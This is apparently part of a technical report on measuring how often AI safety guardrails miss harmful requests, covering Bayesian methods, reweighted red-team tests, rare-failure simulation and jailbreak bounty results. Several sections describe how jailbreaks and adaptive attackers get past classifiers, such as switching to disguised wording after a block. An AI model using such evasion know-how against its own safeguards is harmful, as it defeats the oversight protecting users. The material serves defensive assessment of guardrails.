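The 55.2% figure may be wrong, because other parts of the paper contradict it. The text ranks GPT-4o second of four models on RACE-H, but the table puts it last by a wide margin. The paper also reports an overall success rate of at least 80% for every model, whereas weighting GPT-4o's four scores by the paper's task weights gives 68%. The effect of the task mix would still hold for any two scores that far apart, because it follows from the weighting formula.

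A simulation with known success rates gives a better idea of what HIP-LLM adds. It used four invented subdomains with 100 to 1,000 results each and a true overall success rate of 58.6%. When the assessor wrongly took the task mix from the sizes of the test sets, beta-binomial estimates without pooling were off by 1.27 percentage points. HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical model, was off by 1.28, and HIP-LLM's range of estimates was off by 1.1 to 1.5. Pooling made little difference because every subdomain had plenty of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that all the methods did better with the true task mix. A company with hundreds of demands of each kind may therefore gain more from measuring its operational profile than from using a hierarchical model.

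Pooling should matter more for the supplier, which had only 8 demands involving uploaded files, but the spread should also be harder to estimate. Each domain in the HIP-LLM experiments has just two subdomains, fewer than the supplier's three companies. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the prior on ν, the width of the envelope changed but its centre hardly moved. The supplier had far less data, and changing the prior moves its estimate too.

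HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. This is reasonable for a guardrail that judges each conversation separately, but not for one that monitors an agent through a long task, because blocking one action can change what the agent tries next.

The parameter ranges for an imprecise prior can include values that the assessor meant to exclude. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor believes that a model's success rate in a domain is between 80% and 90%. The paper translates this into a beta prior for μ with a first parameter between 8 and 18 and a second between 2 and 4. The pairs (8, 2) and (18, 2) give means of 80% and 90%, but the method allows every combination, including (8, 4), which has a mean of 67%. The ranges therefore allow a mean failure rate of 33%, when the assessor meant to allow at most 20%. Calculating the mean at each corner of the ranges before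 running the model would have exposed the mistake.

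## Making a cautious claim when the prior is only partly known

A beta prior specifies how plausible every possible miss rate is, and few companies hold beliefs that detailed. HIP-LLM allows ranges for the prior's parameters but still assumes a beta shape. With *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), the assessor has to defend only a partial belief, such as 70% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. CBI uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion, so any other prior that fits would give at least as much confidence.

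Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 for safety-critical software. Researchers have since applied it mainly to reactor protection systems and autonomous vehicles, so using it for a chatbot's guardrail relies on analogy.

### The simplest case

Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the miss rate is at most ε. The company wants to claim that the rate is at most p, which is larger than ε. Its guardrail has handled n independent demands without a miss, which a guardrail with miss rate x would do with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each miss rate by this factor. Confidence in the claim is then the sum of these products for miss rates at or below p, divided by their sum for all miss rates.

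Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove which prior makes that share smallest. The argument has three steps:

1. The assessor has not said how the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is spread above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above p.
2. The worst prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε. Of all the miss rates up to ε, this one makes a run without misses least likely, so the record supports it least.
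3. It puts the whole of 1 − θ just above p. Of all the miss rates that break the claim, this one makes a run without misses most likely.

Only two miss rates are left, and the confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose θ is 0.7, ε is 0.001, p is 0.01 and n is 300. Then (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.741 and (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.049, so the confidence is 0.519/(0.519 + 0.015), or about 97%.

The same result is easier to follow as odds. The assessor starts with odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.3 to 1, and each successful block multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is about 1.009. After 300 blocks, the odds are 15 times higher, at 35 to 1.

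Salako and Muhammad explain that the assessor's actual belief is the partial statement about θ and ε, and that the worst prior is a cautious reading of the evidence. The assessor therefore doesn't have to believe that only two miss rates are possible.

### The belief has to be stricter than the claim

If ε equals p, each block multiplies the odds by 1, so the confidence stays at θ however long the test runs. A company that is 70% sure its guardrail meets a 1% target will still be 70% sure after a million blocks, because it has not ruled out a 30% chance that the miss rate is just above 1%, and no realistic test can distinguish that rate from 1%. If the claim is stricter than ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

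The table shows how many demands without a miss a company needs for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%.

| Believed limit on the miss rate (ε) | θ = 50% | θ = 70% | θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 293 | 209 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 326 | 232 | 83 |
| 0.5% | 585 | 417 | 149 |
| 0.9% | 2,917 | 2,078 | 741 |
| 1% | never | never | never |

Believing that a guardrail's failure rate is below a tenth of the claimed limit is almost as useful as believing that it never fails. The belief is nearly worthless if it only puts the rate just below the claimed limit, so evidence that a guardrail "probably meets the target" contributes little. The company needs grounds for thinking that the guardrail probably does much better than the target.

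The exact binomial method needs 299 demands for the same claim. With ε at 0.1%, CBI needs fewer if θ is above about 56%, and more otherwise. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for vehicles. A RAND Corporation study calculated that an autonomous vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. Under CBI, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The comparison is loose because only CBI's confidence level is a probability that this vehicle is safe.

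### Where the starting confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues would base θ mainly on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, using the fraction that turned out to meet the goal after long operation. They would then lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated operation without failures could raise it again.

Prior confidence can also come from evidence about how a system was developed. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, partly because its developers had to meet SIL 3. Zhao and colleagues' case for vehicles similarly relies on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Engineers could verify a guardrail that blocks a fixed list of commands this way, but not a trained classifier, because nobody can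 yet check its weights against a specification.

This leaves similar systems as the main source of evidence for most guardrails, and there is little data on them. Suppose an assessor knew of three comparable guardrails and all three met the goal. If only 37% of such guardrails met it, all three would still do so 5% of the time. To rule out fractions below 70% at the same 5% level, the assessor would need nine comparable guardrails that all met the goal. Each would also need about 3,000 demands without a miss to show that its miss rate was below 0.1%.

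The invented laboratory supplier could not defend the 70% confidence, used above, that its miss rate is 0.1% or less. The three guardrails whose records it borrowed missed 2%, 3% and 6% of demands. Under the beta prior fitted to those records, the probability of a miss rate that low is about five in a million.

The supplier could defend a weaker statement. Under the same prior, the probability that the miss rate is 5% or less is 79%, and under the widest of the three spreads considered earlier it is about 74%. If the borrowed guardrails are comparable, it is reasonable to round down to 70% to allow for having data from only three companies. With ε at 5%, however, the supplier can only hope to support upper bounds on the miss rate that are well above 5%.

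### After a miss

The supplier has one miss in 60 demands, so the formula for a clean record does not apply. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a few failures because autonomous vehicles do have crashes. The assessor now has to state one more thing: a lower limit, l, below which the true rate cannot lie. With k misses in n demands, the confidence is

θaᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θaᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

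where a is either l or ε, whichever makes the record less likely. This form holds as long as the observed miss rate, k/n, is no higher than p.

Suppose the supplier has 70% confidence that the rate is at most 5% and wants to claim that it is at most 10%, the limit for SIL 1. The result depends heavily on l:

| Lowest possible miss rate (l) | Confidence that the rate is at most 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
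| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 54% |
| 0% | 0% |

After a miss, having allowed for the possibility that the guardrail is nearly perfect counterintuitively reduces confidence in it. If a good guardrail would almost never miss, a single miss is strong evidence that this one is not good. An assessor who sets no lower limit on the failure rate has left open the possibility that it is close to zero.

The supplier can get a lower limit on the miss rate from its outages, because the rate cannot be below u, the probability that the classifier does not run. If u is 0.5%, as in the earlier illustration, the first row applies. The 97% is only slightly below the 98% that the supplier could have claimed with no misses in 60.

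The corresponding 95% upper bound is 9.3%, compared with 5.4% from the full beta prior. Most of that gap comes from not assuming the beta shape. The exact binomial bound, which uses no prior, is 7.7%, so the supplier gets a tighter bound from its own records alone than by adding the partial belief. The partial belief does allow a statement about this particular classifier without a detailed prior.

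In the vehicle study, a failure greatly increased the number of miles needed to support a claim. With θ at 90%, one fatality and a claimed limit of about four deaths per billion miles, CBI required 3.9 billion miles, compared with 0.95 billion under the Jeffreys prior.

### Carrying confidence over to a new version

An earlier version's record can also support a claim. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version handled A demands and the new one B demands, all without a miss. The worst-case confidence in the new version is G/(G + H + J), where

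- G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᴬ⁺ᴮ
- H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᴬ⁺ᴮ
- J = (1 − φ)(1 − l)ᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ

G covers the case in which both versions meet the goal, and H covers the case in which both are just above the claimed limit. J covers the case in which the old version was as good as possible and the new one is just above the limit. If θ + φ is 1 or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

In the first example, the company had 300 demands without a miss, 97% confidence and a lower limit of zero. If it retrains the classifier and is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, its confidence in the 1% claim falls to 79%, and it needs 176 new demands without a miss to reach 95% confidence. If it is only 80% sure, it needs 266 new demands. Starting afresh would take 232 demands, provided that the company could independently defend θ = 70% for the new version.

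More successes for the old version can eventually weaken the claim that can be made about the new one. A very long clean record is evidence that the old version was close to perfect, but it does not rule out J, in which the old version's quality did not carry over. In the vehicle example, after 69 million miles with the old version, the new version still had to drive 19 million miles given 99% confidence in "no worse", and 170 million given 80%.

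A φ of 90% also needs evidence. The developers' expectations are not enough, because the probe's miss rate rose in two of the six model updates shown earlier from Shire and Kim's study. Rerunning stored harmful conversations would give a better basis for φ.

### Doubting that the tests are independent

All these formulas assume that demands are independent, though the effective sample size can account for correlation when it is known. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the case where the assessor is unsure. The assessor states a probability that successive outcomes are positively correlated, and the method again takes the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

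In an example with an on-demand safety system, the assessor was 75% confident that the failure probability was at most 1 in 100,000 and wanted to claim that it was at most 1 in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulated, confidence in the claim rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

The same thing happens in the guardrail example. Suppose we assign 5 percentage points of the 30% doubt to the possibility that outcomes are positively correlated. In the worst case they are perfectly correlated, so a guardrail with a miss rate just above 1% that blocks the first demand also blocks all the others in the test. Confidence in the 1% claim then never reaches 95%. It is 89% after 300 demands, peaks just under 90% at about 400, and drops to 84% at 1,000 and 41% at 3,000.

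Confidence falls because a guardrail that misses one demand in 1,000 should produce about three misses in 3,000. If none appears, the assessor has to consider that the test cases were too easy or that the reviewers cannot recognise a miss. Some isolated misses would be evidence against both possibilities, and Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach 100% with enough further successes. A company with an implausibly clean record should therefore test its reviewers, for instance by planting known misses among the conversations they read.

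Confidence does not fall if the assessor's belief is that the system is perfect (ε = 0). Salako and Zhao's second example is a reactor protection system simple enough that an assessor might be 70% confident it has no faults. The assessor's confidence keeps rising, but only up to a ceiling of about 93% if the doubt about correlation is 5%. No one can credibly claim that a trained classifier is perfect, so this exception applies only to very simple rules.

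### Several beliefs and future demands

Salako and Muhammad generalised the method in November 2025. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and gives a probability to each. The method then gives the worst-case probability that the software will handle the next m demands without failing, given its past successes and failures. As the intervals become finer, this probability approaches the result of an ordinary Bayesian analysis, so an assessor can add beliefs as evidence for them arrives.

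After any failure, the assessor needs at least three intervals, because with two the guaranteed probability is zero, however many successes there have been. The lowest interval contains the near-perfect rates, and after a failure the worst prior puts all of that interval's probability at a rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. The assessor therefore also needs some belief in rates that are small but not near-perfect, which the supplier's lower limit provided. If the upper end of the interval for that belief is too high for the claim, no amount of testing will be enough.

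Salako and Muhammad compare how many past demands CBI and a uniform prior require to support about 99% confidence that 46 future demands will have no failures. The uniform prior requires 4,602 past demands if none failed, or 9,229 if one did. CBI requires roughly 39,000 to 47,000 if none failed and 52,000 to 63,000 if one did, depending on where the intervals end. The beliefs in this comparison were very weak because they came from the uniform prior itself, which assigns a probability of only 0.01% to a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

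The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who finds the worst prior for one quantity and reuses it for another will get an optimistic answer. In the first guardrail example, the worst-case *average* miss rate after 300 clean demands is 0.146%, but reusing the prior that was worst for the 1% claim gives 0.125%. A company that needs both an upper bound and an average for its risk calculation has to run the method twice, once for each.

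### Records that mix misses with false blocks

The published case closest to a guardrail is a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

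Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions, with two missed dangers and two needless interventions, so the overall error rate is 0.008%. If only 20 of those decisions had involved real danger, a number chosen here for illustration, the miss rate would be 10%. If an assessor applied CBI to the overall error rate, the resulting cautious claim would not cover the miss rate.

The study also shows that interventions are difficult to judge, because once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct it from data recorded before the braking. Reviewers can usually judge a chatbot's blocked request from its text, but reviewers of an agent's blocked action face much the same problem as the vehicle analysts. The statistical model assumes that these judgements are correct.

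### Too pessimistic, or too dependent on θ

The guaranteed confidence can be zero even after thousands of successes. Salako and Muhammad (2025) anticipate the objection that this is absurd, and reply that the method can only be as pessimistic as the stated beliefs and the observations allow. A zero means that the assessor has offered nothing that rules out a very bad system, and the remedy is to find evidence that does. Zhao and colleagues add that a disappointing result shows how far the evidence falls short of the claim, and that the vehicle example with θ at 90% needed less testing than the RAND method.

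This answers the charge of pessimism fairly well, but it makes the choice of θ more important. In the first example, raising θ from 70% to 90% cuts the number of demands needed from 232 to 83. The extra 20 points of confidence replace 149 blocked conversations, or about 15 weeks of the supplier's usable demands. An assessor under pressure to approve a launch could raise θ without new evidence, and the worst-case calculation that follows would make the result look rigorous.

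One number is easier to justify and to challenge than a whole distribution, but the assessor still needs evidence for it. Salako and Zhao say that eliciting beliefs is an open problem for Bayesian methods in general. Salako and Muhammad suggest letting the assessor give a range for each probability, which would at least show how much the conclusion depends on that probability.

A company can also work backwards from its claim and report the θ that the claim requires. With 300 demands and no misses, anyone who gives a prior probability of at least 56% to a miss rate of 0.1% or less should be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. For the supplier's one miss in 60, with the lower limit of 0.5%, the claim of at most 10% requires 61% prior confidence in a rate of 5% or less. Readers can then compare the required θ with what they know about similar guardrails and don't have to accept the company's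 own figure.

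## Using red-team tests and allowing for attackers who adapt

The hypothetical laboratory supplier collects about ten usable demands a week but could commission hundreds of red-team tests in a few days. Screening removes such tests from the log, but an analyst can still use them to estimate a miss rate by correcting for how much more common difficult requests are in the tests than in real use.

### Reweighting the tests to match real use

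Suppose the supplier pays chemists to write 200 harmful requests. Half are plainly worded, and half are disguised so that the wording hides what the user wants. The classifier misses 1 of the 100 plain requests and 30 of the 100 disguised ones, or 15.5% overall. But only 3 of the supplier's 60 real demands were disguised, which is 5%. Weighting each result by its share of real use gives

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

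If disguised requests rose to 40% of demands, the same test results would give a failure rate of 12.6%. A changed task mix similarly raised GPT-4o's failure rate in the HIP-LLM experiments.

This is a simple case of *importance weighting*. Let t(x) be the probability that a test is of kind x, and p(x) the probability that a real demand is. The estimate is

q = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/t(xᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the guardrail missed test i and 0 if it did not. Here a plain request has a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and a disguised one has a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The 31 misses therefore count as 1.9 + 3.0 = 4.9 misses, and 4.9/200 is 2.45%.

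Zhao points out that such an estimate is unbiased only under the stated sampling assumptions. Tests of each kind have to resemble real demands of that kind, but professional chemists may disguise a request better than customers do. Testers also have to report the attempts the classifier blocked. If a tester tries ten wordings and reports only the one that got through, a 10% miss rate looks like 100%.

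An even split also estimates the rate less precisely than a test set made up mostly of plain requests. Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, hardly better than the 1.1 points from 200 real demands, because plain requests carry 95% of the weight and the test set has only 100 of them. With 160 plain requests and 40 disguised ones, the standard error would be about 0.8 points. The tests' main advantage is speed, since the supplier would need 20 weeks to collect 200 usable demands.

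The share of disguised requests is also uncertain. When 3 of 60 requests are disguised, the 95% interval for that share runs from 1% to 14%. Across that interval, the estimated miss rate ranges from 1.3% to 5.0%, even if the test results are exactly right. The analyst can also report the share at which the classifier stops meeting its target, which is about 14% for a 5% target.

Importance weighting fails when a kind of demand occurs in use but never in the tests, because t(x) is then zero and there are no results to reweight. Suppose 1% of real demands arrive as images and the guardrail misses all of them. The true miss rate is 3.4%, but a test set without images will still give an estimate of 2.45%, however large it is. An analyst who knows the 1% share can get a cautious estimate of 3.4% by counting all those demands as misses, but no formula can correct the estimate if nobody knows that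 users send images.

A milder version of the same problem occurs when a kind of demand has very few tests. If one test out of 200 represents 20% of real use, it gets a weight of 40, and its result alone moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

### Simulating rare failures in stages

Reweighting helps little when misses are so rare that a test set of ordinary size contains none. *Subset simulation*, which structural engineers have used for over two decades, estimates a very small probability as the product of several larger ones. For a classifier that blocks requests with high scores, it could work like this:

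1. Draw a large random sample of harmful requests and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest scores, which came closest to getting through.
3. Make random variations of these requests, keeping only those that score below the same cut-off, until the sample is back to full size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a substantial share of the sample scores below the blocking threshold.
5. Multiply the shares together. If four rounds each kept a tenth, and 30% of the final sample got through, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 0.003%.

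Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million samples with direct sampling and roughly 100,000 with subset simulation.

The variations in step 3 have to occur in the same proportions as in real use, which is hard to arrange for text. The simulation also relies on the score to guide it towards failures, so it may never reach a group of misses that looks nothing like the low-scoring requests in the early rounds.

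SCARCE is designed for systems without an obvious score. It uses a model's internal activations to measure how close each case is to known failures. Wang and colleagues tested it on *jailbreaks*, attacks that get past a language model's safeguards. One language model repeatedly reworded its requests to another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged whether the responses were unsafe.

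The aim was to estimate how often unsafe responses would occur across all users if a fraction η of them were hostile. With η at 0.1% and attacks succeeding 5% to 25% of the time, the rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. For values of η from 0.1% to 10%, the best version of SCARCE differed from the reference figures by 2.6% on average. But the reference figures came from limited samples and were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the 2.6% does not measure SCARCE's error relative to the true rates.

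SCARCE assumes a value for η instead of estimating it, and doubling that value doubles the result. Wang and colleagues obtained their reference figures by measuring how often the attacks succeeded and multiplying by η. An analyst who assumes the same η could do the same and skip the simulation, because attacks succeed often enough to measure directly. Measuring a 10% success rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 900 independent attacks. Finding out how many users are hostile is harder.

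The method also needed new labelled data for a different style of attack. With the calibration from the original attacks, the estimate was about 42% too low. After recalibration, it was within 3%.

Wang and colleagues' formal guarantee covers only overestimates. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore implies a true probability of at least 1 in 200,000, but sets no upper limit. The paper describes the result as an upper bound, but a company that wants to show its failure rate is low would need an upper bound on the true probability. The experiment also does not measure Llama Guard's own miss rate, because Llama Guard was the judge and any unsafe response it missed counted as safe.

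Subset simulation can work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used an auxiliary model to turn random numbers into prompts and measured how often these led to extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the choice of auxiliary model, so they describe their results as controlled reference measures, which do not estimate how common the behaviour is in use.

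### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast the worst ones in a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that nearly always refuses a query might still give a harmful answer once in a thousand tries.

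They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow predictably with the number of queries. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The table applies this rule to invented numbers.

| Number of queries (n) | −ln p | Elicitation probability (p) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
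| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest values so that the rule becomes linear, then fit a straight line to them. They tested the method on model-generated requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some errors were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50.

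Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer, using importance weighting. The method alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference between the two. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query from 500 samples. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one output of the kind being measured.

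These methods suit systems whose output varies from run to run, including prompted guardrails. A fixed classifier always gives the same text the same score, so each text's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and there are no intermediate values to extrapolate from. An analyst could try extrapolating from the classifier's scores instead, but would have to validate that separately.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Their forecasts therefore account for an increase in traffic but not for a change in the kinds of queries it contains.

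### Testing the neighbourhood of each request

A classifier may block a request but miss a slightly reworded version of it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes such variation in a reliability model. In outline, an analyst divides the possible inputs into small regions whose members should all get the same label, then estimates each region's share of real use and the proportion of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The miss-rate formula from the first section combines these figures into the probability of misclassifying a random input.

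The supplier could try something similar by taking 50 of its stored harmful conversations and writing 20 rewordings of each. If the classifier blocked all 50 originals but missed 40 of the 1,000 rewordings, the estimate would rise from zero to 4%. Because the rewordings come in 50 clusters, they provide much less information than 1,000 independent demands would. They are also useful only if customers might write them.

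Dong and colleagues tested their model on image datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, among other cases. For images, an analyst can define a small region by limiting how much each pixel changes. Text has no such natural measure of change, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

### Why proof that misses exist does not give their frequency

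Dong and colleagues argue that knowing what proportion of nearby inputs fail is more useful than knowing whether any do. The difference matters for *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), in which Kezins, Ekka and colleagues applied formal verification to three toxicity classifiers they had trained. They note that red-teaming can only show that the attacks people tried did not work, whereas a proof covers every point in a defined region.

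They ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and recorded the list of numbers that represents each text just before the final scoring step. They then drew a multidimensional box around these points. The final step computes a weighted sum and converts it into a score that always rises with the sum, so the lowest score in the box comes from the lowest sum:

lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

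Here wᵢ is the weight for dimension i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the edges of the box, and b is a constant. If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. Kezins and colleagues tried both one large box and several smaller ones, and for all three classifiers, every box contained points the classifier would pass.

The proof does not show how often this happens in use. It also does not show that any text corresponds to the points it identifies, because nobody can convert those points back into text. Ordinary testing had already found real misses, with some of the 10,000 texts scoring as low as 0.002. A box drawn around all of the points was bound to fail because it included the points for those texts.

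Kezins and colleagues also fitted normal distributions to the points and calculated what percentage of the fitted distribution each classifier would block. These percentages do not match the results on real texts, although they look like detection rates.

| Classifier | Missed in 100 harmful test texts | Share of fitted distribution below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14 | 45% |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 10% |
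| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 20% |

BERT and GPT-2 missed almost the same number of texts, but the fitted distributions suggest that BERT is more than four times worse. Lowering BERT's threshold reduced its share to zero, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. Neither column estimates a miss rate in use.

A proof that a region contains no misses would be more useful. If an analyst could show that 40% of real demands fell inside that region, those demands would add nothing to the miss rate.

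### Attackers who try again

All the estimates so far treat demands as if users would send them regardless of what the guardrail does. But an attacker who gets blocked can try something else. At a miss rate of 2.45% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0245)²⁰ = 39%

The actual figure depends on how the attacker chooses the next attempt. The table uses the supplier's estimates of 1% for plain requests and 30% for disguised ones.

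| What a user does over 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Resends the same text to a fixed classifier | 2.45% |
| Rewords it each time, but stays with plain or disguised wording | 22% |
| Picks plain or disguised wording at random each time, disguised 5% of the time | 39% |
| Starts with plain wording and switches to disguised after the first block | 99.9% |

The first three rows are averages over users, 5% of whom start with a disguised request. Every row assumes that the outcomes of different wordings are independent. The classifier and its miss rates are the same in every row, so the range from 2.45% to 99.9% comes entirely from differences in users' behaviour.

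Limiting attempts helps. If the supplier suspended every account after three blocks, the 39% would fall to 7% and the 99.9% to 51%. That protection disappears if a suspended user can open another account.

A weakness does the most damage when attackers share it. The supplier receives about 20 harmful conversations a week, so a miss rate of 2.45% would mean about 25 misses a year. Suppose somebody publishes a method that works 90% of the time, and it attracts another 50 harmful conversations a week. If the supplier fixes the weakness after two weeks, the method causes 90 misses and raises the year's miss rate to 10%. If the fix takes eight weeks, the method causes 360 misses and raises the rate to 27%.

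Nobody could have predicted either figure from the pilot, because the method was unknown at the time. The supplier can still measure how long it takes to notice and fix a weakness, and red-teamers can help it estimate how much effort it takes to find a new one.

### What a count per hour of red-teaming supports

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on that effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guardrails on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The guardrails check both users' inputs and the main model's answers.

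Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that obtains detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000 for finding one, and estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours searching (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

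One report at first seemed to show a successful attack. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more *tokens* (words or parts of words) before the answer stopped. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding software and do not count it against the classifier. It would count as a failure if the component were defined to include the code that stops an answer.

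The hours of red-teaming were spent on a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests, not on the later version that increased refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the system using the later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system flagged 0.05% of live traffic while running in the background in a trial, without blocking anything. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, its false-block rate should be no more than about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure misses, so the evidence on those again comes from red-teaming. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

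With no universal jailbreaks found, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the discovery rate of about one per 570 hours for the successor and about one per 1,080 hours for the original prototype, using the lower end of the prototype's estimated hours. The prototype's bound is lower only because people spent more time testing it, so it is not evidence that the prototype was more secure.

If attackers are as skilled as the red-teamers and discoveries occur at a constant rate, the successor's bound has these consequences:

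- One attacker working for 40 hours has at most a 7% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.
- If 50 attackers each work for 40 hours, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 97%.
- Under a Jeffreys prior, another 1,700 hours of the same red-teaming would have about a 29% chance of finding one.

Cunningham and colleagues also report results for three other systems, which they tested while developing the successor. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last column adds exact 95% intervals, calculated on the assumption that discoveries are independent.

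| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |

These are not miss rates, because red-teamers send many queries while developing a single attack and could then use a working attack thousands of times. The counts are also too small to rank the systems reliably. Even if the first two systems had the same underlying rate, the second would account for two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

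The assumption of a constant discovery rate is also doubtful. Four attacks got the previous-generation system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such attack on the second system took 100 hours. If all 405 people invited to test the original prototype had taken part, they would have averaged less than 12 hours each. Many people making short attempts may be much less likely to find a difficult attack than a few persistent experts working the same total number of hours.

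The results for the two-stage version show that the choice of testers matters. No participant in its bounty programme found an attack that got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. A company that reports red-teaming hours should therefore also state how skilled the testers were, what tools they had, and how long each worked.

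## Reporting the estimate and using it in a risk calculation

The hypothetical laboratory supplier has observed one miss in 60 demands, borrowed records from three other companies, and estimated a miss rate of 3.0%. Managers, insurers and perhaps other companies looking for records to borrow will use that figure, so they need to know what it covers and how long it will stay valid.

### What the statement should contain

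Zhao proposes a short record to accompany every reliability claim. It identifies the users and the service, defines what counts as one demand and one failure, describes how people or software judged the outcomes, and gives a review date. For a guardrail, the record should also include the component boundary, the threshold and the false-block rate. It should list any exclusions and borrowed records as well.

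| Element | The supplier's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Guardrail | Input classifier, version 2, threshold 0.5 |
| Component boundary | Weights, threshold, cut-off rule for long inputs, code that stops a flagged conversation; not the chatbot or the text-extraction service |
| Population | Customers using the website during a six-week pilot, nearly all writing in English |
| One demand | The first harmful conversation from each account |
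| Miss | The classifier does not stop the conversation before requested help could reach the user, even if the chatbot refuses |
| Reference judgement | Staff read every conversation |
| Own record | 1 miss in 60 demands; exact 95% upper bound 7.7% |
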